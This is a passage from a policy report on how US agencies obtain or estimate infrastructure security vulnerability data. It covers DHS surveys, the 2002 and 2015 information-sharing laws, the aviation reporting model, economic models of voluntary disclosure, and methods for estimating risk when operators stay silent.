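Companies were less interested in comparisons across a sector. GAO interviewed six industry representatives for the 2017 study, and those from two of the three sectors said that DHS reviews helped individual owners find weaknesses. The representatives disagreed about how useful the combined results would be. One said that a site's scores had little value elsewhere because risks differ so much between companies. Another thought that members of a varied sector would struggle to use sector-wide figures, while a third saw some value in them as a broader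 picture.

Three of the six representatives had no use for estimates of consequences. One said that an owner who knows the threat and its own weaknesses is already in a better position to prevent the damage. The representatives also found little use for complete risk assessments, which took a long time to finish, included unlikely scenarios and did not apply to individual sites.

Six people are too few to represent American industry, but their answers suggest why a review can satisfy an owner without giving the government enough information. The owner wants to know what to fix at its own site. DHS also has to decide which sites need help first, so it needs comparable results from all of them.

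### Staff

Even if every owner had agreed, DHS would have had few advisers to carry out the surveys. It had 88 adviser posts in July 2011, according to GAO. Later GAO studies reported 89 advisers in July 2014 and 82 in October 2017.

The 2,195 surveys in three years come to about eight per adviser per year. At that rate, 82 advisers would complete about 680 a year. If just under a third of these were at high-priority sites, as in DHS's count, the advisers would need more than nine years to survey 2,000 such sites, GAO's illustrative figure. They could finish sooner by visiting fewer of the sites that states and local partners choose. CISA has since taken over the work, so the 2017 staffing figure does not show how many sites its advisers can visit in 2026.

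## Do legal limits on use persuade operators to share?

A use limitation is a binding rule on what an agency may do with information it receives, such as a ban on using it for enforcement. It differs from a secrecy rule, which limits who may read an operator's vulnerability data. If a dam operator reports that a gate doesn't lock, a secrecy rule keeps the report from the public, but a regulator who reads it can still impose a fine unless a use limitation forbids that. Congress offered operators both protections in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 and again in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

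### What the 2002 act protects

The 2002 act covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that is not normally public. Infrastructure is critical if its loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, the online text of the current rules, three kinds of material qualify:

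- actual, potential or threatened attacks
- a system's ability to resist attack, including vulnerability assessments, security tests and risk audits
- operational problems and their solutions, such as repairs or insurance, where these relate to an attack

The owner must submit the material voluntarily, meaning that DHS has not used a legal power to obtain it. An assessment that an owner sends to support an application for a DHS security grant still counts as voluntary.

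The statute, as printed by GovInfo, excludes from protection anything an owner submits during regulatory proceedings or as a basis for a licence or permit. DHS's rules narrow this exclusion to the department's own proceedings and licensing decisions. A dam owner can therefore send DHS an assessment already filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the statute will protect the DHS copy. The commission can still act on its own copy.

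The owner must attach an express statement, in these or similar words, that the material is "voluntarily submitted to the federal government in expectation of protection from disclosure". A signed note must also certify that the information is not customarily public.

In return, the act exempts the submission and the owner's identity from the Freedom of Information Act, which otherwise lets anyone request federal records.

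The act also bars agencies and private parties from using the submission directly in a civil case without the owner's written consent. DHS's rules extend this ban to the exchange of documents before a trial, and to drafts and copies that the owner keeps. This largely addresses the fear that an assessment will become evidence of negligence. But people harmed by a flood could still try to prove the same weakness by other means, such as by questioning the guard who reported the broken gate. The ban does not apply to criminal prosecutions.

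The rules let agencies, including regulators, use a submission only for purposes that suit the act, including securing infrastructure. They may not use it for "any other collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the owner and the programme's manager agree in writing. The rules do not define "collateral", so it is unclear whether a regulator could use a submission to order repairs to the north gate. The regulator could argue that the order secures the dam, which the act allows, while the owner could argue that it is a regulatory use the rules forbid. Given this uncertainty, a cautious lawyer might advise the owner not to share the information.

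### One submission, step by step

Suppose a private dam owner has an assessment which finds that the north gate doesn't lock and that a former contractor still has a working password. Under the current rules, it would travel as follows:

1. The owner sends the assessment to the programme office at CISA, or to a federal employee elsewhere whom the programme's manager has authorised to receive it. Protection begins on arrival and continues unless the office finally decides that the material does not qualify.
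2. The office contacts the owner within 30 calendar days. If the express statement is missing, the owner has another 30 days to supply it. After that, the office can add the statement itself or tell the owner that the submission does not qualify.
3. The manager decides whether to validate the assessment. For categories of material that the manager has approved in advance, other authorised officials can apply the protective marking. Validation also settles that the owner submitted the information in good faith.
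4. The office marks the document. The wording, which FindLaw reproduces, states that the document is exempt from public disclosure and warns that unauthorised release may lead to criminal and administrative penalties.
5. The manager can then share the assessment with federal, state and local agencies, after taking steps to ensure that they use it only for appropriate purposes. Each agency must appoint an officer to oversee how its staff store and handle such material, and a CISA database records where it goes.
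6. CISA can use the assessment to warn other dam owners, but it must protect the identity of the source and any commercially sensitive details.

### How owners responded

The programme accepted only 266 submissions in roughly its first two years, when DHS had not explained how it would use them. Owners later shared much more through DHS's security surveys and assistance visits. Advisers protected the information they collected by using the act's express statement, which most owners in the roughly 2,800 reviews between 2008 and 2011 presumably signed.

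The act may have removed an obstacle for those owners, but free help probably did more to persuade them. Many advisers still heard legal objections from owners who declined.

When DHS invited comments on updating the rules in 2016, the Association of American Railroads wrote that "the industry's lack of confidence that submitted information will be properly protected" materially undermined the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy* (2021). The railroads doubted that officials at every level of government would keep the information safe, and that leakers would face real punishment. This is one trade association's opinion, and the quoted passage mentions no actual leak. But companies decide whether to share based on what they believe, and the doubt about punishment had some foundation, since state officials could face much lighter penalties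 than federal ones.

The rules did not change until December 2022. In the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal, CISA described the changes as editorial. One change replaced an "and" with an "or". The old wording had implied that owners had to make two separate statements to protect material they submitted electronically. None of the changes added penalties for leaks.

The Colonial Pipeline Company, which suspended fuel shipments after a ransomware attack in May 2021, also did not report the attack promptly, despite the act's protections. CISA's acting director told a congressional committee that the company had not immediately told his agency about the attack or shared technical details that might have helped it protect other targets. Besides bad publicity and regulatory penalties, companies may fear a falling share price, according to the Congressional Research Service.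 The 2002 act is meant to address some of these fears, so Colonial either did not trust it or had another reason to wait.

### What the 2015 act adds

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only computer security. It lets companies share information about cyber threats and defences with one another and with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must first remove personal information.

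The act calls the basic unit of this information a cyber threat indicator. Most indicators concern attackers, such as the address of a malicious website, but the legal definition also includes security vulnerabilities. DHS built a system called Automated Indicator Sharing to distribute indicators. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, so that the equipment can send and receive indicators automatically. Government agencies supply most of the indicators, so the system mainly carries threat information from the state to companies. Companies can also share through other routes, such as an industry group, and keep the act's protection.

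The act's liability shield stops people from suing a company for monitoring its networks or sharing indicators as the act allows, but it does not excuse bad security. If a bank shares the address of a website that thieves used to steal its customers' passwords, the customers could not sue it for sharing the address, but they could still sue it for failing to prevent the theft. The act also exempts shared information from federal and state disclosure laws and protects companies from antitrust claims when they share with competitors. A company that shares a legally privileged document does not lose the privilege, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

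The act limits use more clearly than the 2002 rules do. Government agencies may not use indicators that companies share under the act to regulate those companies' lawful activities, and the ban expressly includes enforcement action. But agencies may use the information to develop new cybersecurity rules. A company could report a weakness without risking a fine and later have to comply with a rule that its report prompted.

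### Two lapses

Congress gave the 2015 act a life of ten years. Since then, it has depended on short extensions attached to spending laws:

- **30 September 2025:** The act expired as a government shutdown was about to begin.
- **12 November 2025:** The president signed the spending law that ended the shutdown, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) records. It revived the act until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again.
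- **3 February 2026:** The president signed the law named in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026). It extended the act to 30 September 2026 and, according to Wiley Rein, applied retroactively from the first expiry.
- **2 September 2026:** The president signed another stopgap, announced in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the act's end date to 11 December 2026.

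At the start of December 2026, the act was therefore in force but would expire within days. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that Congress had not yet agreed on spending totals for the year, though the White House had sent Congress requests for the next stopgap spending bill.

A longer extension was stalled with the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own bill after a procedural vote failed in July. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, had also held up renewal because he wanted it to address his concerns about free speech.

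The lapses should show how much companies care about legal protection, because the law expired while the threats continued. During the first lapse, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that the act still protected information shared before it expired but not anything shared afterwards. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 gained protection only when Congress renewed the law retroactively, which it could not have counted on at the time.

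Reports differ on how much the lapses in protection reduced sharing. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the effect on sharing as limited. Neither source gives figures. Even a measured fall would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with the shutdown, and companies may have shared less simply because fewer officials were at work.

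In July 2025, GAO said the government's work under the act had contributed positively to the sharing of threat information, according to a timeline in *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, an article by the security vendor Bright Defense. That work included distributing the government's own threat indicators, so the finding does not show that the liability shield persuaded companies to reveal their weaknesses.

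### AI models and laboratories

The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 act does not specifically mention AI. The act still covers ordinary computer security at an AI laboratory. A developer that finds a flaw in its servers, or identifies hackers trying to copy its model weights, can share that information like any other company. The act should also cover a flaw that an AI model discovers in somebody else's software. According to Federal News Network, industry groups told House leaders in July 2026 that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws, depended on the act's protections.

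It is less clear whether the act covers flaws in a model itself. The act defines a security vulnerability as a feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A prompt that tricks a model into revealing another customer's data probably fits this definition. A prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon may not, because it doesn't necessarily give anyone unauthorised access to data or computers. The House defence bill would add a definition of AI to the act, but that alone might not settle the question.

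The 2015 act also leaves out much of what a developer security assessment examines, such as the guards at a data centre. The 2002 act covers physical security, but only for critical infrastructure and the systems that affect it. A model that helps run a power grid might qualify, but it would be harder to argue that a laboratory's unreleased weights do. Neither act requires a developer to share any information.

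### The aviation model

Since 1976, American aviation has instead used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their regulator, funds the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA had started its own scheme in 1975 but soon decided that it would work better if someone other than the regulator received the reports.

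A pilot who enters the wrong airspace, for example, fills in a form with a separate strip for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the pilot about it. They then return the strip as proof that the pilot filed a report, and remove identifying details before publishing anything in a public, searchable database.

The pilot gets two kinds of legal protection. First, an FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the agency to use the report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension, though it can still record the violation. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days, and the violation must have been inadvertent. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it excludes pilots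 whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, generally around 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These totals aren't directly comparable with the 266 submissions under the 2002 act, because aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, and a report may describe a single moment of confusion rather than every weakness at a site. Some pilots no doubt file mainly to protect their licences. Their reports can still be useful, but this makes the number of reports a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

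### What would work for security

An independent recipient is probably the easiest feature to copy. A body with no enforcement powers could reassure operators, as NASA reassures pilots. But its records would describe unrepaired weaknesses, so they would need much stronger protection than records of pilots' mistakes.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill in Congress, would copy part of this model for incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but give it no power to regulate. The board's findings could not be the basis for civil or criminal liability. However, the board would sit inside CISA, so it would be less separate from the government's security agencies than NASA is from the FAA.

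Removing names from reports works less well for security flaws than for aviation hazards. A report that two runway signs are easy to confuse helps every pilot who uses the airport, and publishing it harms nobody. A report about a flaw in a common type of dam controller helps attackers as well as owners until the manufacturer supplies a repair, whether or not it names the dam. And if a report about a single site is detailed enough to be useful, an attacker may be able to work out which dam it describes.

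Anonymity would also prevent an agency from estimating the vulnerability of a particular dam or AI laboratory. Through ASRS, the FAA learns about hazards in the aviation system, but not which pilot made a mistake. An agency could receive the operator's name in confidence and leave it out of anything it published, but the operator would then have to trust the agency again.

ASRS also takes reports from individuals, so an airline that wants to stay silent cannot easily stop all of its pilots from reporting. A dam owner, by contrast, controls whether DHS sees its assessment. A confidential channel for guards and engineers could get around a reluctant owner, but the government would learn only what those employees knew and would have to protect them from both their employer and the regulator.

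The waiver of penalties may be the most useful feature, because it gives pilots something in return for reporting a mistake. Under the 2002 act, by contrast, an owner who reports a weakness is no better off than one who hides it if a regulator later finds it independently.

A security regulator could offer a similar bargain and waive the fine if the owner reports a weakness promptly and repairs it by a deadline. Consider again the invented dam whose owner would lose $1.2 million a year, after its own savings, by making a repair that benefits people downstream. Suppose inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance each year of finding the weakness if the owner hides it:

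- Cost of hiding the weakness: 0.1 × the fine
- Cost of reporting and repairing it: $1.2 million a year

If the annual fine exceeds $12 million, the owner saves money by reporting. Without the repair condition, it could report the weakness, avoid the fine and leave the gate broken. The government would then know about the danger, but people downstream would be no safer.

This bargain depends on a credible threat of punishment. Pilots value the waiver of penalties because the FAA has other ways to discover their mistakes, such as radar. A regulator that licenses dams could offer owners a similar waiver, but DHS could not, because it had no power to penalise them.

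## How can risk be estimated when some operators stay silent?

When some operators refuse a review, an agency can still work out the best and worst cases for the whole group. Suppose an agency has reviewed 45 of 100 sites, the same share of critical dams that DHS had reviewed by March 2011, and found 20 deficient, meaning below a set standard. It knows nothing about the other 55, so the total number of deficient sites could be anywhere from 20 to 75.

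- If none of the 55 is deficient: 20 of 100 = 20%
- If all of the 55 are deficient: 75 of 100 = 75%

The true share lies somewhere in that range, whatever the owners' reasons for refusing. To get a single figure, the agency has to assume something about the silent sites:

- If they resemble the reviewed sites, 44% of them (20 ÷ 45) are deficient, and so are 44% of all 100.
- If they are twice as likely to be deficient, 89% of them are, which makes about 69% of all 100.

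An official who reports 44% is making the first assumption, perhaps without noticing. The 45 reviews can't be used to test that assumption, because they cover no silent sites. Studying the same 45 sites more closely would not remove the selection bias.

Even the wide range assumes the reviews are accurate. If reviewers missed a serious fault at some of the 25 sites that passed, the upper limit is above 75%. That could easily happen with a review like the DHS survey, which records a site's defences without testing them.

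The range is narrow enough for some decisions. Suppose a warning to every owner is worth sending if at least 10% of sites are deficient. The agency can send it at once, because 20% are deficient even in the best case. A repair programme that pays for itself only if more than half the sites are deficient is harder to judge, so the agency has good reason to look for more information.

### Random samples and volunteers

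The agency could pick 20 of the 55 silent sites at random and review those. Suppose it finds 12 deficient, or 60%. Because chance chose the 20, they are a fair guide to the other 35:

- Estimate for the silent sites: 60% of 55 = 33
- Estimate for all sites: (20 + 33) ÷ 100 = 53%

The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of this size is about 18 percentage points. That puts the number of deficient silent sites between 23 and 43, and the deficient share of all 100 sites between about 43% and 63%.

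Now suppose that 33 of the silent sites are deficient, but the agency reviews 20 volunteers instead of a random sample. Owners of good sites are more willing to come forward, so only 4 of the 20 are deficient. The agency has now found 24 deficient sites among 65, so its simple estimate drops from 44% to 37%, further from the true 53%. The range of possible values has narrowed to between 24% and 59%, because each review removes one unknown site. But 29 of the 35 sites still silent are deficient, and the agency can't tell that from its data.

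A random sample works only if the chosen sites take part. If 5 of the 20 refuse, and 9 of the other 15 are deficient, then between 9 and 14 of the 20 are deficient. The estimate for all 100 sites is then between 45% and 59%, before adding sampling error, which is still much narrower than 20% to 75%. An agency that cannot compel owners to take part could therefore concentrate on persuading a few randomly chosen ones, with repeated visits or help with repairs, instead of spreading the same effort over all 55. DHS chose sites by their importance or at a state's request, so its results could not serve as a random sample.

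Counting sites also gives a small dam the same weight as a large one. An agency can usually estimate the consequences of a failure without the owner's help. Among sites whose operators stay silent, it could therefore try to review every one whose failure would be catastrophic and a random sample of the rest.

### Silence as bad news

An operator's refusal to disclose may itself be evidence about a site's security. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that, under certain conditions, silence should be treated as bad news, which leads more parties to disclose until everybody does. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Milgrom also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator.

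Suppose every operator has a security score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and wants the agency to think its score is high. The agency judges each silent operator by the average score of the silent group.

1. If nobody discloses, the agency judges everyone at 0.5. Operators above 0.5 gain by disclosing.
2. Once they have disclosed, the average of those still silent is 0.25. Operators between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too.
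3. The average falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on, until only an operator with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the same reasoning to students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. An operator can always disclose everything, so it will stay silent only if the agency then judges it at least as favourably as it would if it disclosed everything. A sensible agency's judgements are right on average, so if silence made some operators look better than they are, it would make others look worse, and those others would disclose. The agency therefore ends up judging every operator at its true score.

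The argument needs several conditions:

- The agency can check what an operator discloses, so lying is impossible.
- Disclosure costs the operator nothing.
- The agency can tell when an operator is holding something back.
- The operator always gains from a better opinion of its security.

Milgrom acknowledges that his model assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". An agency usually can't check such a statement from a dam owner.

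The condition that operators gain from the government's good opinion is also doubtful for voluntary reviews. DHS could not fine a dam owner for a low score, so the owner might not have cared much what DHS thought. Some security managers could even use a low score to argue for a bigger budget. If poor security attracts grants, the well-protected sites are the ones with a reason to stay silent, so silence suggests good security.

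Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. An inspector with one day at a site should draw the same conclusion if the owner chooses what to show. If the owner produces three of ten test results, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the inspector should assume that the other seven scored 0.7 or lower.

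### Operators that do not know their score

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information to disclose but cannot prove that they have none, so investors cannot distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news.

Suppose that 75% of operators know their security score and 25% do not. Let T be the score below which an operator that knows its score stays silent. An operator with a score of exactly T gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average score of the silent group. That group contains:

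- operators that do not know their score: 0.25 of the total, with an average of 0.5
- operators that know their score is below T: 0.75 × T of the total, with an average of T/2

T = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75T × T/2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75T)

This simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 1/3.

Of 100 operators, 50 disclose their scores, 25 hide a score below 1/3, and 25 have no score. A silent operator is therefore as likely to have no score as to be hiding a low one. The agency's best estimate of its score is 1/3, which is well below the overall average of 0.5 but far above the 0 that unravelling would imply.

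Operators that know their security is weak can hide among those that are silent because they don't know their scores. If 99% of operators knew their scores, only those scoring below about 0.09 would withhold them. A law requiring operators to assess themselves could therefore make silence more revealing, even if they need not submit the results, because they could no longer plausibly claim to have no results.

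Smith notes that the uninformed group could equally consist of managers who do not care about the share price, or who know the facts but cannot credibly convey them. The dam operators that had no authority to release their assessments would belong to this group, so we cannot infer from their silence how secure they are.

### Operators that fear the cost

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows their own score, but disclosing it has a cost. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, traces the main result to this cost, which creates a threshold below which managers withhold what they know. Verrecchia's model includes investors' dislike of risk, which Smith leaves out to simplify the calculation.

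Suppose the cost is 0.2, measured on the same scale as the score. An operator discloses only if its score minus 0.2 is at least as high as the agency's judgement of silent operators. Everyone below the threshold T is silent, so their average score is T/2. At the threshold:

T − 0.2 = T/2, so T = 0.4

The 40% of operators that score below 0.4 stay silent, and their average score is 0.2. An operator that scores 0.3 is better than the agency thinks, but it would keep only 0.1 after the cost of disclosing, compared with 0.2 if it stays silent.

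In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure may be the expense of producing and verifying information, or the loss of a commercial advantage. The model does not include the fear of not knowing how disclosed information will be used. Counting that fear as a disclosure cost is an interpretation, but it fits what owners told GAO and DHS about lawsuits, leaks and regulators.

If the interpretation is right, a credible limit on how the information is used that cut the cost from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the silent share, from 40% to 20%. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody would disclose. The silent share also depends on how much operators value the agency's good opinion. Halving that value has the same effect as doubling the cost, so if an agency has little to offer, operators may all stay silent even if owners' fears are modest.

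Smith mentions a common objection that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the company discloses. This seems likely for security, because a damning assessment would do an owner more harm in court than a good one. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 0.4 for a score of 0 to 0 for a score of 1, so that it still averages 0.2. The threshold then satisfies T − 0.4(1 − T) = T/2, which gives T = 0.44. The change makes little difference in this example.

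The two explanations for silence lead to different estimates:

| | Dye: 25% do not know their score | Verrecchia: disclosure costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operators that stay silent | 50% | 40% |
| Average score of those that disclose | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Average score of those that stay silent | 0.33 | 0.20 |

An agency that assumed silent operators were as secure as those that disclose would overestimate their average score by 0.33 in Dye's case and by 0.50 in Verrecchia's. To choose between the models, the agency needs to know whether an operator has assessed itself. It could ask for the date of the last assessment, which reveals much less than the assessment itself.

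Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that better information from other sources can leave a decision-maker worse off if disclosure is costly. An operator that expects the agency to discover the truth anyway has less reason to disclose it.

These models show the direction of the bias better than its size. According to Smith, managers often disclose bad news, and a 2020 study found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often they do so in company forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. The models also assume that an operator knows its score before deciding whether to disclose it, but owners agreed to a DHS survey before seeing their scores. The models therefore fit better when a government requests an existing assessment than when it offers a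 new one.

### Penalties and the decision to test

Operators can choose not to know their scores, and disclosure rules affect that choice. In Dye's example, the agency judges an untested operator at 1/3. An operator that takes a test can disclose a score above 1/3 and hide a lower one. Its average judgement is then:

(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 0.56

Testing therefore improves the expected judgement by 0.22, and an operator will pay for a test that costs less than that.

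Suppose a new rule forces operators to disclose every test result but does not force them to test. Only untested operators are silent, so the agency judges them at the overall average of 0.5. Operators that test will also be judged at 0.5 on average, since they can no longer hide bad results. An operator that cares only about the agency's opinion therefore won't pay for a test, because it can expect no gain from one.

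Real operators also test to find and repair faults, but a penalty can outweigh this benefit. For example, suppose an owner has a 30% chance of having a serious weakness, which a $50,000 test would find. Finding and repairing the weakness is worth $500,000 to the owner, net of repair costs. The regulator fines owners $1 million for any serious weakness that becomes known, and its inspectors have a 10% chance of finding one that the owner has not tested for.

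- Testing, if there were no fine: 0.3 × $500,000 − $50,000 = a gain of $100,000
- Testing, with the fine: $100,000 − 0.3 × $1 million = a loss of $200,000
- Not testing, with the fine: 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 million = a loss of $30,000

The fine makes it cheaper for an owner not to test. If the regulator fined owners only for weaknesses they had left unrepaired, testing would again bring a gain of $100,000, while not testing would still cost $30,000. Waiving the fine for repaired weaknesses, as suggested earlier for owners that report them, would therefore encourage testing as well as reporting. The regulator could also make testing compulsory, but an owner that feared the results might hire an undemanding tester.

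### Expert judgement

An agency that can't get data from operators can ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, a method known as expert elicitation. A careful agency asks each expert a precise question, records their reasons and disagreements, and later compares their estimates with what happened.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that DHS often fell short of this. The council advised the US government on science, and its committee examined six of the department's risk models and methods. Threat estimates depended on which experts were available. The committee wanted DHS to document the experts' assumptions and dissenting views, and to track how accurate they proved over time.

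One of the six was Terrorism Risk Assessment and Measurement (TRAM), a software tool first used by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. To calculate vulnerability, TRAM multiplied three expert estimates, each between 0 and 1. They covered the chances that a site's defences would deny access, detect an attack, and stop an attack once detected. The committee considered the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.6 fairly arbitrary, but small differences grow when multiplied:

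- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125
- 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 73% more

Committee members asked the contractors behind TRAM whether anyone had validated it. The contractors said that experts had not seen it produce counterintuitive results, or that when experts had, the contractors had adjusted the model. This check shows only that the model's results agree with what the experts already believed.

The National Research Council still saw some value in TRAM, because it made its users think systematically about risk. In one project, a computer simulation showed that a bomb could do more damage to a Port Authority site than the authority's engineers had expected. Another round of expert scoring might not have revealed this. The TRAM team then compared combinations of reinforcement and physical security, and the authority chose one it could afford.

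Expert scores can also look far more precise than they are. In a DHS example with invented data for central Chicago, security improvements raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, which DHS presented as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06%. It pointed out that if each figure could be wrong by 20%, the true values might be 63 before the improvements and 55 after.

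### Default values and scenarios

Assessors can also fill gaps by using the same default value for everyone. FEMA set vulnerability to 1.0 in its formula for security grants, as if every attack would succeed. According to the National Research Council, FEMA had neither the staff nor the time to analyse each applicant. In most of these grant programmes, threat counted for 20% of the risk score and consequence for 80%. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula nearly used population as a substitute for risk. The Council's committee recommended that FEMA say openly what it was doing, but did not ask it to stop.

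Setting vulnerability to 1.0 by default gives the upper limit on risk. This is cautious for a single site but does not help an agency tell strong sites from weak ones. If the default applies to everybody, it also gives owners no reason to disclose. If an agency used 1.0 only for silent operators, well-protected ones could improve their rating by showing their defences. However, in a grant programme that gives more money to higher-risk sites, the same rule would give operators a financial reason to stay silent.

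Scenario analysis lets an agency examine risk without choosing a single estimate. The agency might ask what would happen if all the silent operators' dams above a city had the worst weakness found at the reviewed dams, and whether emergency services could cope. The answer can help the agency prepare, but it does not show how likely the scenario is.

DHS used standard attack scenarios, which could miss a method that nobody had tried. It also held exercises in which specialists imagined new kinds of attack. The National Research Council supported these exercises but found no formal process for deciding when a new idea should enter the models. It warned that a long list of speculative attacks could make planning harder.

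The committee was more enthusiastic about models of what happens to a whole network when a site stops working, whatever the cause. Analysts can use these models to identify the substations or bridges whose loss would harm a region most, even if the owners have disclosed nothing about their security, but not to determine which ones an attacker could most easily disable.

Except for natural disasters, the National Research Council found no DHS risk analysis method that was yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had established that the methods were valid and reliable. Analysts could check flood models against decades of river records, but even in mature fields like this, estimates were often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. A model of terrorist attacks on sites whose operators stay silent is unlikely to be more precise.

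### AI in infrastructure

Federal agencies still struggled to estimate likelihood when they assessed the risks of AI, more than a decade after the committee's 2010 findings. In October 2023, an executive order gave the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in that sector. The order concerned the use of AI in places such as power grids and water systems, not security at the companies that develop it. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments.

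GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, checked them for six basic activities. None of the assessments fully covered all six:

| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Matching those measures to specific risks | 0 |

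Most assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but only one estimated how likely a threat was to exploit a vulnerability. Without that estimate, an agency cannot rank the dangers by risk. Nearly all the assessments proposed safeguards anyway, such as backup systems and switches to shut down a compromised AI system.

The agencies complained about the 90-day deadline, and most said that AI uses were changing quickly and that they had little data on them. DHS was also partly responsible for the incomplete assessments, because the template in its guidance did not include likelihoods, levels of risk, or a link between each risk and a safeguard. An agency could therefore follow the template and still fully or partly omit three of the six activities. GAO does not say that operators withheld information.

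CISA, which coordinates this work, issued a new template in August 2024, in which it asked agencies to match safeguards to particular uses of AI and to express risks in percentages or rankings. But GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix this and expected to issue further guidance by 31 March 2025.

In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS had moved the expected completion date to 31 March 2027 because, it said, a wider federal review of infrastructure policy had paused related work.

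## What can an agency learn without receiving the operator's vulnerability data?

Some weaknesses are visible from outside. If a water company connects a controller to the internet and never updates it, anyone who looks can find the problem, including the government. An agency can also test products, track attackers and listen to employees. It can sometimes learn from vulnerability data that never leave the operator, by reading them on site or receiving only a conclusion or a total.

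### Scanning from the internet

An agency can scan a range of internet addresses to learn which devices answer and what software they appear to run. It can then compare the results with a list of known flaws to identify devices that probably need repair.

CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* describes the agency's free scanning service. An operator enrols by email, and scanning typically begins within three business days. CISA then continuously monitors the operator's public internet addresses, sends a weekly report, and warns separately of urgent flaws. A second service examines websites. The legal basis is the operator's consent, as with a security survey, but scanning does not require a day-long site visit.

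According to CISA's *2024 Year in Review*, almost 1,000 organisations involved in elections were receiving the weekly reports. CISA also says that organisations typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year of enrolling, but it doesn't compare them with organisations that never enrolled. An operator that asks for a scan probably means to act on the results, so the service may be responsible for only part of the reduction.

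Outside scans look for the weaknesses that most attackers use. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that a CISA review published in August 2026 found that most compromises in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years came from opportunistic criminals who searched the internet for exposed, known flaws. But an outside scan of a dam would not detect a gate that doesn't lock or a password that a former contractor still has. It would also miss flaws that aren't publicly known, which a foreign intelligence service is more likely to use than an ordinary criminal.

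A scan of an AI laboratory might find a neglected server but would show little about the controls on access to model weights, which mostly operate inside the network.

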